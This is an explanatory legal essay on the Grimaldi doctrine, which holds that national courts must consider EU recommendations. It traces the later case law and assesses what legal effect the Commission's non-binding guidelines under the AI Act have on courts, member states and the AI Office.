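# The Grimaldi doctrine and the legal effect of EU AI soft law

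## What did the Court of Justice decide in Grimaldi?

In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (Case C-322/88, 1989), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on the legal effect of recommendations, which are non-binding acts of the EU's institutions. It held that a recommendation gives individuals no rights that they can enforce before a national court, but that national courts must take recommendations into consideration when they decide disputes. This obligation, known as the Grimaldi duty, is the usual starting point when someone relies on a non-binding EU document in court.

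The duty matters for AI because much of the detail in the EU's AI rules is in non-binding documents. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, also issues guidelines on how it interprets the Act, most of them under Article 96. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 is a voluntary code for companies that provide AI models able to perform a wide range of tasks. Neither the guidelines nor the Code is called a recommendation, so *Grimaldi* does not directly settle what a judge must do with them.

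### Binding acts, soft law and two routes to the Court

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the EU institutions adopt five kinds of act (European Union, 2012). A regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose how to achieve it. A decision is binding, but if it specifies addressees, it binds only them. Recommendations and opinions "shall have no binding force".

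Soft law includes more than recommendations. The legal scholar Francis Snyder defines it as rules of conduct that in principle have "no legally binding force but which nevertheless may have practical effects". Ştefan's *European Competition Soft Law in European Courts* describes this as the most frequently quoted definition. Guidelines, notices and codes of practice all fit it, but unlike recommendations, they are not listed in Article 288.

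A national court with a case before it can ask the Court of Justice what a piece of EU law means or whether it is valid. The Court answers with a preliminary ruling. According to the Court's note on the procedure, the Court does not decide the dispute itself; the national court does that, in accordance with the ruling. An annulment action, by contrast, challenges an EU act directly before the EU courts, and it cannot be brought against recommendations. The member states have renumbered the relevant Treaty articles twice since 1989, so older texts cite them by different numbers.

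| Subject | EEC Treaty (in 1989) | EC Treaty | TFEU (today) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of EU act | Article 189 | Article 249 | Article 288 |
| Preliminary ruling | Article 177 | Article 234 | Article 267 |
| Annulment action | Article 173 | Article 230 | Article 263 |

### The dispute in Brussels

Salvatore Grimaldi, an Italian, worked in Belgium from 1953 to 1980. In May 1983 he asked the Fonds des maladies professionnelles, the Belgian fund for occupational diseases, to recognise as occupational his Dupuytren's disease, which thickens the tissue of the palm and gradually bends the fingers. Grimaldi attributed it to vibrations from the pneumatic drill he had used. The fund refused because the disease was not on the Belgian list.

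He challenged the refusal before the Brussels labour court, which ordered an expert report. The expert found that he had Dupuytren's disease, which was not on the Belgian list, but that it could be likened to a disease caused by overstrain of the peritendinous tissue, the tissue around the tendons. That disease was listed at point F.6(b) of the European schedule of occupational diseases. On 23 July 1962 the Commission had recommended that the member states introduce this schedule into their national law.

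In the Court of Justice's account, only the expert's comparison linked Dupuytren's contracture to the European schedule, though Ştefan writes that the schedule mentioned the disease itself. Grimaldi therefore had to establish both that the schedule had some legal effect in a Belgian court and that his disease was close enough to the entry.

The second route was through another Commission recommendation, 66/462 of 20 July 1966, which favoured a "mixed" system of compensation. The labour court had to consider whether, under such a system, Grimaldi could try to prove that his disease came from his work even though it was not on the national list.

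Both ideas remain recommendations. In December 2025 the Commission replaced the previous version of the schedule with *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/2609* (2025). The Commission again asks member states to introduce the schedule into national law "as soon as possible", and to take steps towards compensating workers who can prove that an unlisted disease is occupational. Overstrain of the peritendinous tissue is entry 506.22 in the French text, but Dupuytren's disease has no entry of its own.

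On 28 October 1988 the labour court stayed the case and asked the Court of Justice whether the European schedule had gained direct effect, meaning that an individual could rely on it before a national court. The labour court asked the Court to assume that the schedule was clear, unconditional and sufficiently precise, and that it left the state no discretion about the result. It added that Belgium had still not formally transposed the recommendation after more than twenty-five years. Lawyers make the same arguments about directives, which an individual can in some circumstances rely on against a state that has failed to implement them on time. The labour court was in effect asking whether a recommendation could gain direct effect in the same way.

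### How the Court reached its answer

The Court first had to establish that it could answer a question about non-binding acts. In paragraph 8, it reasoned that the Treaty expressly excludes recommendations from annulment actions, but the article on preliminary rulings has no such exclusion, so the Court can rule on the validity and interpretation of all acts of the institutions. The Court had also already interpreted recommendations in two 1970s judgments, *Frecassetti* and *Van Ameyde*.

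A recommendation that nobody can challenge directly may therefore still come before the Court through a national dispute. Bobek (2017), in *Belgium v Commission*, concluded that national courts can refer questions about a recommendation's validity as well as its interpretation, though he knew of no case in which one had asked about validity. He wrote as an Advocate General, a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges rule, and his opinion did not bind them.

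The Court then extended the question to cover the 1966 recommendation as well as the 1962 one, and read it as asking whether the two acts created rights for individuals where a state had adopted no measure to implement them. Citing its 1982 judgment in *Becker*, it recalled that regulations are not the only acts capable of direct effect (paragraph 11). It had to decide whether these two acts could have binding effects of any kind. The title "recommendation" was not conclusive, because the choice of form cannot change the nature of an act (paragraph 14), so a court has to check whether the content matches the title.

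The Court briefly checked whether the acts were true recommendations by looking at the Treaty articles that the Commission had cited in the preambles. Article 155 gave the Commission a general power to make recommendations. Articles 117 and 118 concerned social policy, and the Court had held in 1987 that Article 118 respected the member states' competence in that field, with the Commission organising cooperation between them. The Court did not examine the wording of the recommendations clause by clause, although its statement that content prevails over form might have suggested that it would. It concluded from the legal bases, in paragraph 16, that these were true recommendations, which the Commission did not intend to bind even the states it addressed. They therefore could not create rights for individuals. Belgium had no obligation to adopt the schedule, so Grimaldi could not hold Belgium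 to it.

The delay did not help Grimaldi either. In paragraph 17 the Court held that the passage of more than twenty-five years had no bearing on the legal scope of the 1962 recommendation. The comparison with directives fails here because a state that misses a directive's deadline breaches an obligation, while a state that leaves a recommendation unimplemented breaches none, so the individual has no default to rely on.

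That settled the question as the labour court had put it, but the Court went on, explaining that it wanted to give a complete answer. It held in paragraph 18 that the recommendations were not without any legal effect, because national courts are "bound to take recommendations into consideration in order to decide disputes". People still cite this part of the judgment, but the Court gave very little support for it. It cited no Treaty article or earlier judgment, and the only legal effect it identified was the duty itself.

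The two halves of the ruling are consistent only if we distinguish binding effect from legal effect. Serhii Lashyn's Verfassungsblog post *Soft Law's Increasing Clout* (2024) summarises the first half as a decision that recommendations had no legal effects, then has to add that they were not without effect altogether. The Court more carefully denied that the recommendations had *binding* effects, and a judge may still have to consider a text that lacks those.

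### Two versions of the duty

The Court of Justice worded the duty of national courts to take recommendations into consideration differently in two parts of the judgment. In paragraph 18, it singled out recommendations that shed light on the interpretation of national measures adopted to implement them, and recommendations designed to supplement binding Community (now EU) provisions. In the operative part, the formal answer at the end of the judgment, it mentioned neither situation and held that national courts must take recommendations into consideration in particular where these can shed light on the interpretation of other national or Community provisions.

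The operative part is broader. Under its wording, it is enough that the recommendation helps a judge interpret a national or Community provision, even if the national provision does not implement the recommendation or the Commission did not set out to supplement the Community provision.

Grimaldi's own case suggests that the difference between the two wordings matters, even though neither list of examples is closed, since the Court introduced both with "in particular" (*notamment* in French). The Court had framed the question on the basis that no national measure implemented either recommendation, which rules out the first situation in paragraph 18. It also pointed to no binding Community rule on occupational diseases that the recommendations might supplement, so the second situation does not obviously apply either. The labour court had to apply Belgian rules that Belgium had not adopted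 in response to the Commission. The operative part clearly covers that task, while paragraph 18 covers it only through the words "in particular". The broader reading is therefore better if the duty was to be of any use to the court that had asked the question.

The narrower wording, in paragraph 18, is nonetheless better known. The Court of Justice's official English summary follows it, and Bobek and Lashyn both quote it. Bobek even describes the duty as arising in interpreting national law that implements a recommendation, which is only the first of the paragraph's two situations. The choice of wording may matter less for the AI Act. The Act is a binding regulation, and a document that explains or fills out its provisions comes close to the second situation, provided that the duty extends to such documents at all.

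### What the Court left open

The Court did not say how much weight the Brussels labour court should give the European schedule. If Belgian law had allowed compensation only for the diseases on the national list, even a judge who studied the schedule carefully would have had no Belgian provision to interpret in its light. If the list had contained a loosely worded entry on tendon disorders, the schedule might have been decisive, but the Court did not say whether it should have been.

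Bobek described two extreme readings of what it means to take a recommendation into consideration. National courts might have to interpret national law in conformity with it, as they must try to do with directives, or they might be free to glance at it and then disregard it completely. He doubted that the Court had meant to go as far as the first reading, given the words it chose. Benjamin, Liguori and colleagues, in *Taking Soft Law Into Account… of Course!*, found the judgment's role in national law still ambiguous more than thirty years later.

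It is also unclear which documents the duty covers. The case concerned two recommendations, and the Court confined its answer to recommendations. If the duty exists because a text helps interpret other provisions, there is no obvious reason to limit it to one kind of text, and detailed guidelines may well be more helpful than a recommendation. If it exists because the Treaty lists recommendations among its acts, it does not cover guidelines and codes. Bobek noted in 2017 that the Court had until then recognised this interpretative effect only for recommendations.

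The Court framed the duty as one for national courts. It did not say whether the fund should have considered the European schedule before rejecting Grimaldi's claim, and almost three decades later Bobek still treated the duties of national authorities as an open question. This gap matters in practice for AI because companies will usually deal with a regulator before they go to court.

The Court did not specify any consequence for ignoring a relevant recommendation. A judge who does so has presumably made an error of law, but the Court did not say whether that error is enough to overturn the decision on appeal, or whether it allows the losing party to claim anything from the state.

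## What must a national court do when it takes soft law into consideration?

Under any interpretation of *Grimaldi*, a national court must read a relevant recommendation before it decides a case. Interpretations differ on what the judge must do if he or she finds the recommendation unpersuasive.

### Two readings of the duty

On the minimal reading, the judge must read the recommendation, address it in the judgment and give reasons for any departure from it, but remains free to depart. Cuyvers and van Dam (2021), in *Where soft law meets CILFIT*, come close to this when they describe a recommendation as a mandatory interpretation aid, which a court must use in interpreting the law but need not apply. They report that scholars generally understand the duty this way. A duty to give reasons goes further. Bobek considered it as a middle position but thought it unstable. In his view, judges have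 to justify a departure only when the source is binding, so requiring them to justify departing from a recommendation would make the recommendation binding.

A judge can have a duty to answer a point based on a recommendation without having a duty to accept it. Judges often have to explain why they reject a party's main argument, and this does not make the argument binding.

On the stronger reading, the court follows the recommendation unless it has a reason not to. Benjamin and colleagues come closest to this view. They propose a "soft duty to apply" that varies in strength with the situation, and they reject both a duty to interpret national law consistently with soft law and a mere duty of effort.

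The two readings give different results when a provision has two tenable meanings, the recommendation supports one, and the judge slightly prefers the other. Under the minimal reading, the judge can adopt the preferred meaning and explain why, but under the stronger reading, a slight preference is not enough to depart from the recommendation. The words "take into consideration" fit the minimal reading better, since they do not make either meaning the starting point.

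### When a court may depart from a recommendation

The best support for the stronger reading is *KPN* (Case C-28/15, 2016), which concerned the prices that telecoms operators charge one another for delivering incoming calls. In 2009 the Commission recommended a cost model known as pure BULRIC, which counts only the additional cost of delivering those calls. The Dutch regulator used it to cap prices for 2013 to 2016, and KPN and other operators challenged the caps before the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal had previously required the regulator to deviate from the recommendation (EU Law Analysis, *The building of a Digital Single Market*, 2016). This time it asked the Court of Justice how far it could deviate.

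The EU's framework directive on telecoms required national regulators to take the "utmost account" of the recommendation. The Court held that a regulator could depart from the recommendation only if it considered the recommended model inappropriate, and that it had to give reasons based on the facts of the case. The Court then recalled the Grimaldi duty and set a similar limit for courts reviewing the regulator's decision, which could depart from the recommendation only where they considered this necessary on grounds related to the individual case, such as the characteristics of the national market.

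So a judge may have grounds to depart from pure BULRIC if something is unusual about the Dutch market, but not because they think it is a poor model everywhere. According to Telecompaper's *EU court bypasses European Commission on termination rates*, the Court also ruled that the tribunal could examine whether another method would also meet the aims of the EU rules, but could not make the regulator prove that its measure actually achieved them.

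Under *KPN*, judges may depart from an EU recommendation, as *KPN price caps can depart from EU recommendation, court rules* (Franklin, 2016) emphasised on the day of the judgment. But the condition attached to this freedom makes *KPN* more demanding than *Grimaldi*.

The stricter condition in *KPN* should not be read into every use of the Grimaldi duty. In that case, the legislature had told regulators to take "utmost account" of the recommendation, and a tribunal free to substitute its own preferred model on appeal would have undone that instruction. Those words would add very little if every recommendation had the same force. Cuyvers and van Dam also place *KPN* among the cases in which legislation gives soft law some of its legal effect. In *BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka* (Case C-501/18, 2021), the Court cited paragraph 41 of *KPN* for the general duty to take recommendations into consideration,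 not for the stricter condition. The minimal reading therefore fits the judgments better when a recommendation has no such statutory backing, although the Court has never expressly adopted it.

### Does the duty cover guidelines?

The Court has used different verbs for different documents.

| Judgment | Document | Who was to consider it | "Must" or "may" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grimaldi* (1989) | Commission recommendations | National courts | Must |
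| *Kreussler* (Case C-308/11, 2012) | Guidance document related to the Medicinal Products Directive | National courts | May |
| *Expedia* (Case C-226/11, 2012) | Commission competition notice | National competition authorities | May |
| *Baltlanta* (Case C-410/13, 2014) | Commission guidelines on structural funds | National courts | Must, by analogy with *Grimaldi* |

*Kreussler* is the clearest evidence against a general duty. The Court said only that national courts may take the guidance document into account, even though it could help them apply the directive, which is the kind of help that justified the duty in *Grimaldi*.

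*Expedia* is weaker evidence, although people often discuss it alongside *Grimaldi*. In a notice, the Commission had set thresholds below which it would not regard an agreement as appreciably restricting competition. The European Court of Justice (2012) held that a national authority could take these thresholds into account but did not have to, and could still act against an agreement below them if it did appreciably restrict competition. The Centre for Competition Policy (2013) called this result neither surprising nor controversial. The ruling concerns what an authority may do, so it does not directly limit the duty that the Court had imposed on judges in *Grimaldi*.

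The Court's reasons in *Expedia* do extend further. According to Competition Policy International's summary, national authorities had not declared that they would comply with the notice, the Commission had published it in the C series of the Official Journal rather than the L series for binding measures, and it was only a source of guidance for national authorities and courts. The point about publication carries little weight, because the gambling recommendation in *Belgium v Commission* appeared in the L series and the General Court, the EU's lower court, held that this had no bearing on whether it was binding.

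*Baltlanta* supports the opposite view, because it extended the duty to guidelines. That is hard to reconcile with Bobek's remark in 2017 that the Court had recognised this interpretative effect only for recommendations. Cuyvers and van Dam, writing in 2021, knew of no other judgment that had done so. They advise caution about going further, because recommendations are the most formal kind of guidance and the Commission does not publish some of the others. One of their examples is guidance on ploughing permanent grassland, which the Commission put on a little-known wiki.

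The case law does not yet establish a general duty to consider guidelines. A party has a good argument for one, by analogy with the document in *Baltlanta*, where the Commission has formally adopted and published guidelines that supplement binding rules. For a working paper or an online list of questions and answers, *Kreussler* suggests that a court may use the text if it helps.

### A recommendation in a damages claim

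The duty also applied in *BT*, where a depositor sued Bulgaria's central bank. On 20 June 2014 the Bulgarian bank KTB ran out of liquid funds and suspended payments. Once the competent national authority was first satisfied that a bank had failed to repay deposits, an EU directive required it to determine formally, within 21 days, that they had become unavailable. The central bank put KTB under special supervision but made no such determination. BT received the guaranteed 196,000 leva (about €100,000) only on 4 December, and claimed interest on that sum as well as the money that the guarantee did not cover.

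By then the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that oversees national bank supervision, had issued a recommendation to the central bank and the deposit guarantee fund. In it, the EBA concluded that the central bank had breached EU law by failing to make the determination. The Court of Justice held that the Bulgarian court had to take the recommendation into consideration in the damages claim. It added that people harmed by the breach had to be able to rely on the recommendation to establish the state's liability, even though the EBA had not addressed it to them.

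This is hard to reconcile with the ruling in *Grimaldi* that recommendations create no rights for individuals, unless BT's right came from the directive and the recommendation only helped to show that the central bank had infringed that right. The Court had already held in *Kantarev* (2018) that the relevant provision of the directive had direct effect, and that the failure to make an explicit determination was a sufficiently serious breach.

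A harder objection, from Hubkova (2021) in *Judicial Review of EU Soft Law*, is that BT relied on a finding of breach in the preamble to the EBA's recommendation rather than on the steps it recommended. The Grimaldi duty concerned texts that help a judge interpret the law, whereas this finding recorded that an authority had already broken it. Hubkova doubts that a national court could read such a finding and then decide the opposite, and suspects that "take into consideration" was a euphemism for treating it as binding.

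The Court did not say what would happen if the Bulgarian judge disagreed with the EBA, but its ruling shows that the agency's conclusions are open to correction. The EBA had treated the decision to put KTB under supervision as a determination that its deposits were unavailable. Under *Kantarev*, that determination had to be explicit, so the Court declared the recommendation invalid to that extent.

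According to Hubkova, this was the first time the Court had declared part of a non-binding EU act invalid, which confirmed in practice what Bobek had thought possible in 2017. The consequences were small because the error was in one sentence of the preamble, and the steps recommended to the central bank and the fund remained intact. The Advocate General had proposed only that the national court disregard the mistaken part, which would have had much the same effect on BT's claim.

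### Challenging soft law

A state that objects to a recommendation cannot bring an annulment action, which is the most direct route to the Court. In 2014 the Commission issued detailed recommendations on online gambling, covering matters such as player accounts, advertising and the information websites should display. It also invited member states to name regulators, collect data and report back by set dates. Belgium called the text a "hidden directive" and sought its annulment. The General Court dismissed the action as inadmissible, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in *Belgium v Commission* (Case C-16/16 P, 2018).

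As in *Grimaldi*, the Court did not treat the act's title as conclusive. It held that any act intended to have *binding* legal effects can be challenged in an annulment action, even if it is called a recommendation. But the Court considered the gambling text a genuine recommendation, an exercise of the institutions' power "to exhort and to persuade". Hubkova finds the test for genuineness shallow because it is based only on the wording, the content and the drafter's intention.

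Bobek had urged the Court to allow the action. He pointed out that in *ERTA*, the 1971 judgment on which the test rests, the Court had asked only whether an act was intended to have legal effects, and that later judgments had added the word "binding" without a clear explanation. He proposed asking whether a reasonable addressee would conclude that the act's author expected it to do something, and would probably change its behaviour. This would depend on whether the text looked like finished legislation, how precise its demands were, and whether it came with indirect means of enforcement, such as reporting duties or public criticism. It would also matter whether the author could impose sanctions on the same addressees in the same field, just as an invitation to send comments by noon on Friday, in his example, means something different from a boss than from a colleague.

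Bobek acknowledged the counterargument that recommendations let the Commission try out ideas before it proposes legislation, and that it would lose some of that flexibility if anyone could challenge them in court. He answered that experiments must still respect the limits of the Commission's powers, and that his test would allow challenges only to texts that went beyond ordinary recommendations.

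The objection to the Court's position is that soft law can influence national courts' decisions without being open to an annulment action. Arnull (2018), in *EU Recommendations and Judicial Review*, calls it "patently inconsistent" that recommendations escape annulment because they are not binding, yet national courts are bound to consider them. He also argues that the Commission can bypass the Parliament and the Council by issuing a recommendation that some states will follow and all national courts must consider.

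The distinction between binding and legal effects resolves the alleged inconsistency, but not the concern about judicial protection. If a recommendation can change the outcome of a close case, the losing party has a legitimate interest in showing that the Commission had no power to adopt it. Arnull would have preferred the Court to deny recommendations any legal effect, which would have meant abandoning the Grimaldi duty. Bobek had offered this as a fallback. Judges could then use a recommendation as they use academic commentary, or ignore it without explanation.

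The Court cannot annul non-binding acts, but it said in *Grimaldi* that it can rule on their validity when a national court refers the question under Article 267. It confirmed this for guidelines in *FBF* (Case C-911/19, 2021), where a French banking federation challenged the national supervisor's decision to comply with EBA guidelines on how banks design and market retail products. National authorities had to make every effort to comply with the guidelines and explain any refusal, but the Court still considered them non-binding and not open to annulment. It nevertheless examined their validity strictly, even though no measure had applied them individually to the federation, and upheld them.

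Together, *BT* and *FBF* show that soft law can be judicially reviewed. The indirect route is still not as good as the direct one, because a party can only ask for a reference, and the national court decides whether to make it. The indirect route is especially awkward for a member state. As Bobek pointed out, a government that objects to a recommendation might have to implement it first and then challenge it in its own courts, or wait for a suitable dispute to arise.

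For agencies such as the EBA, the Court's approach is also stricter than the text of Article 263 requires. As Hubkova notes, the article exempts recommendations of the Council, the Commission and the European Central Bank from review. Agencies' acts need only be intended to produce legal effects for third parties, and the article does not require those effects to be binding.

### Must a court of last instance refer?

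The indirect route depends on national courts referring questions to the Court of Justice. A court whose decisions cannot be appealed must normally refer an unresolved question of EU law. Under *CILFIT* (1982), it need not do so if the answer could not affect the outcome, or if the correct answer is obvious. Under *Foto-Frost* (1987), no national court may itself declare an EU act invalid. The Court of Justice has not said whether these rules can oblige a court to refer a question about soft law.

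Cuyvers and van Dam argue that there should generally be no such obligation. Requiring references would help to keep EU law uniform, but it would reduce national courts' autonomy and strengthen rules that the EU had not adopted through the procedures for binding law. They make exceptions where soft law has more legal force, including:

- state aid guidelines that bind a member state, as the Court held in *IJssel-Vliet* (1996);
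- soft law to which EU legislation gives special weight, as in *KPN*;
- guidance that a member state has written into its own binding law.

One proposal for ordinary recommendations under *Grimaldi* is a "duty-light", which would require a last-instance court to refer a question to the Court of Justice only if there were serious doubt about what the recommendation meant and the possible meanings led to significantly different outcomes. Benjamin and colleagues go further and would apply *CILFIT* and *Foto-Frost* wherever EU soft law is at issue.

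For questions of interpretation, the disagreement may have little practical effect. A court that is unsure about guidelines explaining a directive is often unsure about the directive too, and the ordinary duty to refer then applies. Validity is different, because the directive may be clear while the guidelines go beyond it. The Advocate General in *FBF* thought *Foto-Frost* unnecessary for the validity of non-binding guidelines, since nobody has to apply them uniformly. But if each national court could reject guidelines as invalid, courts might take the same document into account in one member state and not in another. That is a good reason to require a reference whenever a court intends to treat soft law as invalid rather than merely unpersuasive.

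### How Dutch courts use Commission guidance

Research on Dutch courts suggests that judges often follow guidance more readily than *Grimaldi* requires. Cuyvers and van Dam report findings from van Dam's 2020 doctoral study, which covered habitat protection, agricultural subsidies and the free movement of EU citizens in the Netherlands. The courts frequently cited Commission guidelines and generally applied them without explaining why or questioning their validity. The study found no preliminary references in these three areas about the interpretation or validity of a guidance document. Cuyvers and van Dam do not say how many rulings the study examined, so the findings describe a pattern in one country but do not measure how common it is.

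Dutch judges sometimes departed from the guidance. In a series of cases between 2010 and 2013, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal considered a Commission guideline under which farmland with more than fifty trees did not qualify for aid. It held that the Dutch paying agency could not apply the limit strictly, even where a binding ministerial regulation had adopted it, because the underlying EU regulation required attention to individual circumstances. The tribunal did not declare the guideline invalid or ask the Court of Justice about it. The Court later allowed a similar departure in *KPN* based on the facts of the case, but the tribunal relied on the binding regulation.

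The Dutch courts also described the status of guidance inconsistently, calling it an interpretation aid with certain legal effects in one ruling and a policy reference point that a minister could take into account in another. Most rulings did not discuss its status. Guidance may also influence a court that does not mention it. When the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, referred the *Briels* case on habitat protection, it mentioned none of the Commission's guidance, although this dealt extensively with the measures in dispute. In interviews, its members said that they regularly consult such documents but do not necessarily cite them.

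## What legal effect do the Commission's AI Act guidelines have?

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply the Act in practice, so courts that are as willing to follow Commission guidance as the Dutch courts will soon have plenty of it on AI. The guidelines are not binding, but their legal effect differs for national courts, member states, the Commission itself and the companies that rely on them.

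### The guidelines so far

Article 96 lists subjects that the guidelines must cover "in particular", including the prohibited practices, the transparency obligations and the definition of an AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the list with effect from 27 July 2026. The Commission must now also explain the duties of deployers (organisations that use AI systems) under Article 26. By 1 August 2027 it must publish guidelines on how the Act's requirements fit with EU product law, and it must involve the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The amendments did not make the guidelines binding.

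| Subject | First published | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 4 February 2025 | Formally adopted in July 2025 |
| Definition of an AI system | 6 February 2025 | Final text published |
| General-purpose AI models | 18 July 2025 | Final text published |
| Transparency obligations | May 2026, as a draft | Final text approved on 20 July 2026 |
| High-risk classification | 19 May 2026, as a draft | Draft, with a final version planned for the end of 2026 |

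Article 96 does not list general-purpose AI models, but the words "in particular" leave its list open. The high-risk guidelines have their own legal basis in Article 6(5), which set a deadline of 2 February 2026 that the Commission missed. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The delay does less harm because the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

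The Commission can publish guidelines months before it formally adopts them. The AI Act's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, before the guidelines on them existed in every official language. The European Commission (2025) therefore approved the content first and stated that the guidelines would apply only once it had formally adopted them. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) dates the formal adoption to July 2025, just before the penalty rules took effect on 2 August.

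In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Commission again approved the text and put off formal adoption until the translations were ready, although the obligations applied from 2 August 2026. The web page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted but gives no date for formal adoption. It offers them in 23 languages, but not in Romanian.

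A judge may find an approved draft persuasive, but a party would find it hard to argue that the judge must consider guidelines that the Commission says do not yet apply.

The Commission also acknowledges the limits of its final guidelines. When it published those on prohibited practices, it described them as non-binding and left authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. It takes the same position in paragraph 6 of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

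### National courts

A national court may use the guidelines to interpret the Act, as *Kreussler* confirms for a comparable document, and it may disagree with them. The Court of Justice has imposed the Grimaldi duty mainly for recommendations, so whether a national court *must* consider the guidelines has to be inferred.

Once the Commission has formally adopted the guidelines, the argument that judges must consider them is fairly strong by analogy with *Baltlanta*, because the guidelines explain a binding regulation. It would also be odd if judges had to consider a recommendation that the Commission issued on its own initiative but could ignore guidelines that the Parliament and the Council told it to write.

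Article 96 does not settle whether courts must consider the guidelines, though. The guidelines are useful to companies and regulators even if courts never consult them, so the legislature may have required them without meaning to impose any duty on courts. *Kreussler* also remains an obstacle to finding such a duty, because the Court said only that national courts "may" take a guidance document into account.

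If the duty applies, the minimal reading fits best. The AI Act does not require courts to take "utmost account" of the guidelines, so the stricter condition in *KPN* has no obvious basis here.

Courts should be especially careful when an authority relies on the guidelines to support a fine. Penalties need a basis in law, and non-binding guidelines cannot provide one if the Act does not. If the Commission has interpreted a prohibition more broadly than its wording allows, a company facing a fine can ask the court to apply the Act alone.

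Little of this has been tested in practice. No well-known judgment had cited any of the AI Act guidelines by early December 2026, although a lower court may have done so without attracting attention. The obligations are recent, and the recitals to the Digital Omnibus mention delays in setting up the national authorities whose decisions would lead to such cases. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* predicts that courts and authorities will probably find the prohibited-practices guidelines persuasive.

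### Member states and their authorities

The AI Act itself requires member states, in Article 99(1), to lay down rules on penalties and to implement those rules properly, "taking into account the guidelines" that the Commission has issued under Article 96. The European Parliament and Council kept these words when they amended the paragraph in 2026.

The duty makes more sense if it covers not only parliaments but also regulators, which implement the penalty rules by deciding who has committed an infringement. On a narrower reading, it concerns only penalties. A parliament would have to consider the guidelines when it sets the scale of fines, but a regulator would not have to consult them when it decides whether a company has broken the Act. That reading fits poorly with the content of the guidelines, which mostly explain what the Act requires or prohibits and contain little that would help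 anyone set a fine.

On that wider reading, an AI regulator would have to consider the guidelines but could reach a different result. It would have less freedom than the competition authority in *Expedia*, which could disregard the Commission's notice, but more than the telecoms regulator in *KPN*, because "taking into account" is weaker than taking "utmost account".

In practice, national authorities are likely to start from the guidelines. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German federal network regulator, acknowledges on its web page *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding, but bases its whole overview of the prohibitions on them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in its briefing *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach to high-risk systems. Under Article 70(8), a national authority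 that issues its own advice on the Act must take the Commission's guidance into account "as appropriate".

### Which authority supervises the system, and which court hears the case

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, but the amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model where the same provider, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

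The first group has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for systems related to products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, and for systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also remain responsible for certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

The AI Office's competence covers the providers of these systems. It covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking.

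| Situation | Supervisor | Court for a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| A developer offers an assistant built on its own model | AI Office | General Court |
| A designated search engine includes an AI system | AI Office | General Court |
| A start-up builds a system on another company's model | National authority | National court |
| An employer uses a system bought from an unrelated company | National authority | National court |

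The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a company can ask the EU courts to annul an Office decision that binds it. The courts can also cancel, reduce or increase fines. National judges have only a small role in these cases. Where national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

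Under this division, two disputes about one product can go to different courts. If a developer sells an emotion-recognition system built on its own model and an unrelated employer uses it, the developer would challenge a fine at the General Court and the employer would go to a national court. Both might rely on the same passage of the guidelines. The national judge could ask the Court of Justice what the Act means, whereas the General Court would decide that question itself, subject to appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

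The Grimaldi duty applies to national courts, so it does not govern how the General Court treats the guidelines. In cases against the AI Office, the guidelines have effect mainly because the Commission limits itself by publishing them.

### How far the guidelines bind the Commission

The self-binding effect is easiest to see in *Dansk Rørindustri* (Case C-189/02 P and others, 2005), which concerned a cartel in insulated pipes for district heating. The Commission had calculated the companies' fines under guidelines it published in 1998. The Court of Justice held that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them. If it then departs from them without justification, it may breach general principles of EU law such as equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations.

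The companies still lost. They objected that the guidelines were adopted after the conduct for which they were being fined, but the Court held that they should have foreseen that the Commission might raise the level of fines. A company can therefore hold the Commission to guidelines that are in force, but it cannot expect the Commission's policy to stay the same.

In *Kotnik* (Case C-526/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that a Commission communication on state aid to banks limited the Commission's own discretion but did not bind member states. The Commission had published the communication during the financial crisis to explain when it would approve such aid. It expected shareholders and holders of subordinated debt to bear part of the losses first. Slovenia's Constitutional Court asked whether the communication was binding after the country had cancelled shares and subordinated debt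 in several rescued banks. Under the ruling, the Commission had in principle to approve aid that met the communication's conditions, but it also had to consider exceptional circumstances that might justify aid that did not.

National authorities under the AI Act are in Slovenia's position, not the Commission's. An employer cannot accuse a national authority of breaking a promise in the guidelines, because the authority did not make that promise. If the authority publicly adopts the guidelines as its own policy, national law may require it to follow them, depending on the member state.

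The AI Office, by contrast, is bound by the Commission's guidelines to the extent that they govern its discretion. It has to choose whether to investigate, whether to accept a company's commitments under Article 75b and how much to fine. If the Commission published guidelines on any of these choices, *Dansk Rørindustri* would apply almost directly.

Most of the existing guidelines instead interpret the Act. The Commission has no discretion over what the Act means, and it cannot make a prohibited practice lawful by describing it as permitted. Equal treatment also does not entitle one company to an unlawful advantage because another has received it. If the AI Office fined a provider for a practice that the guidelines list as allowed, the General Court would decide for itself whether the Act prohibits the practice. If the Act does prohibit it, the finding of infringement would stand, and the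 provider's better argument would be that the Commission should not fine it for following the Commission's own advice.

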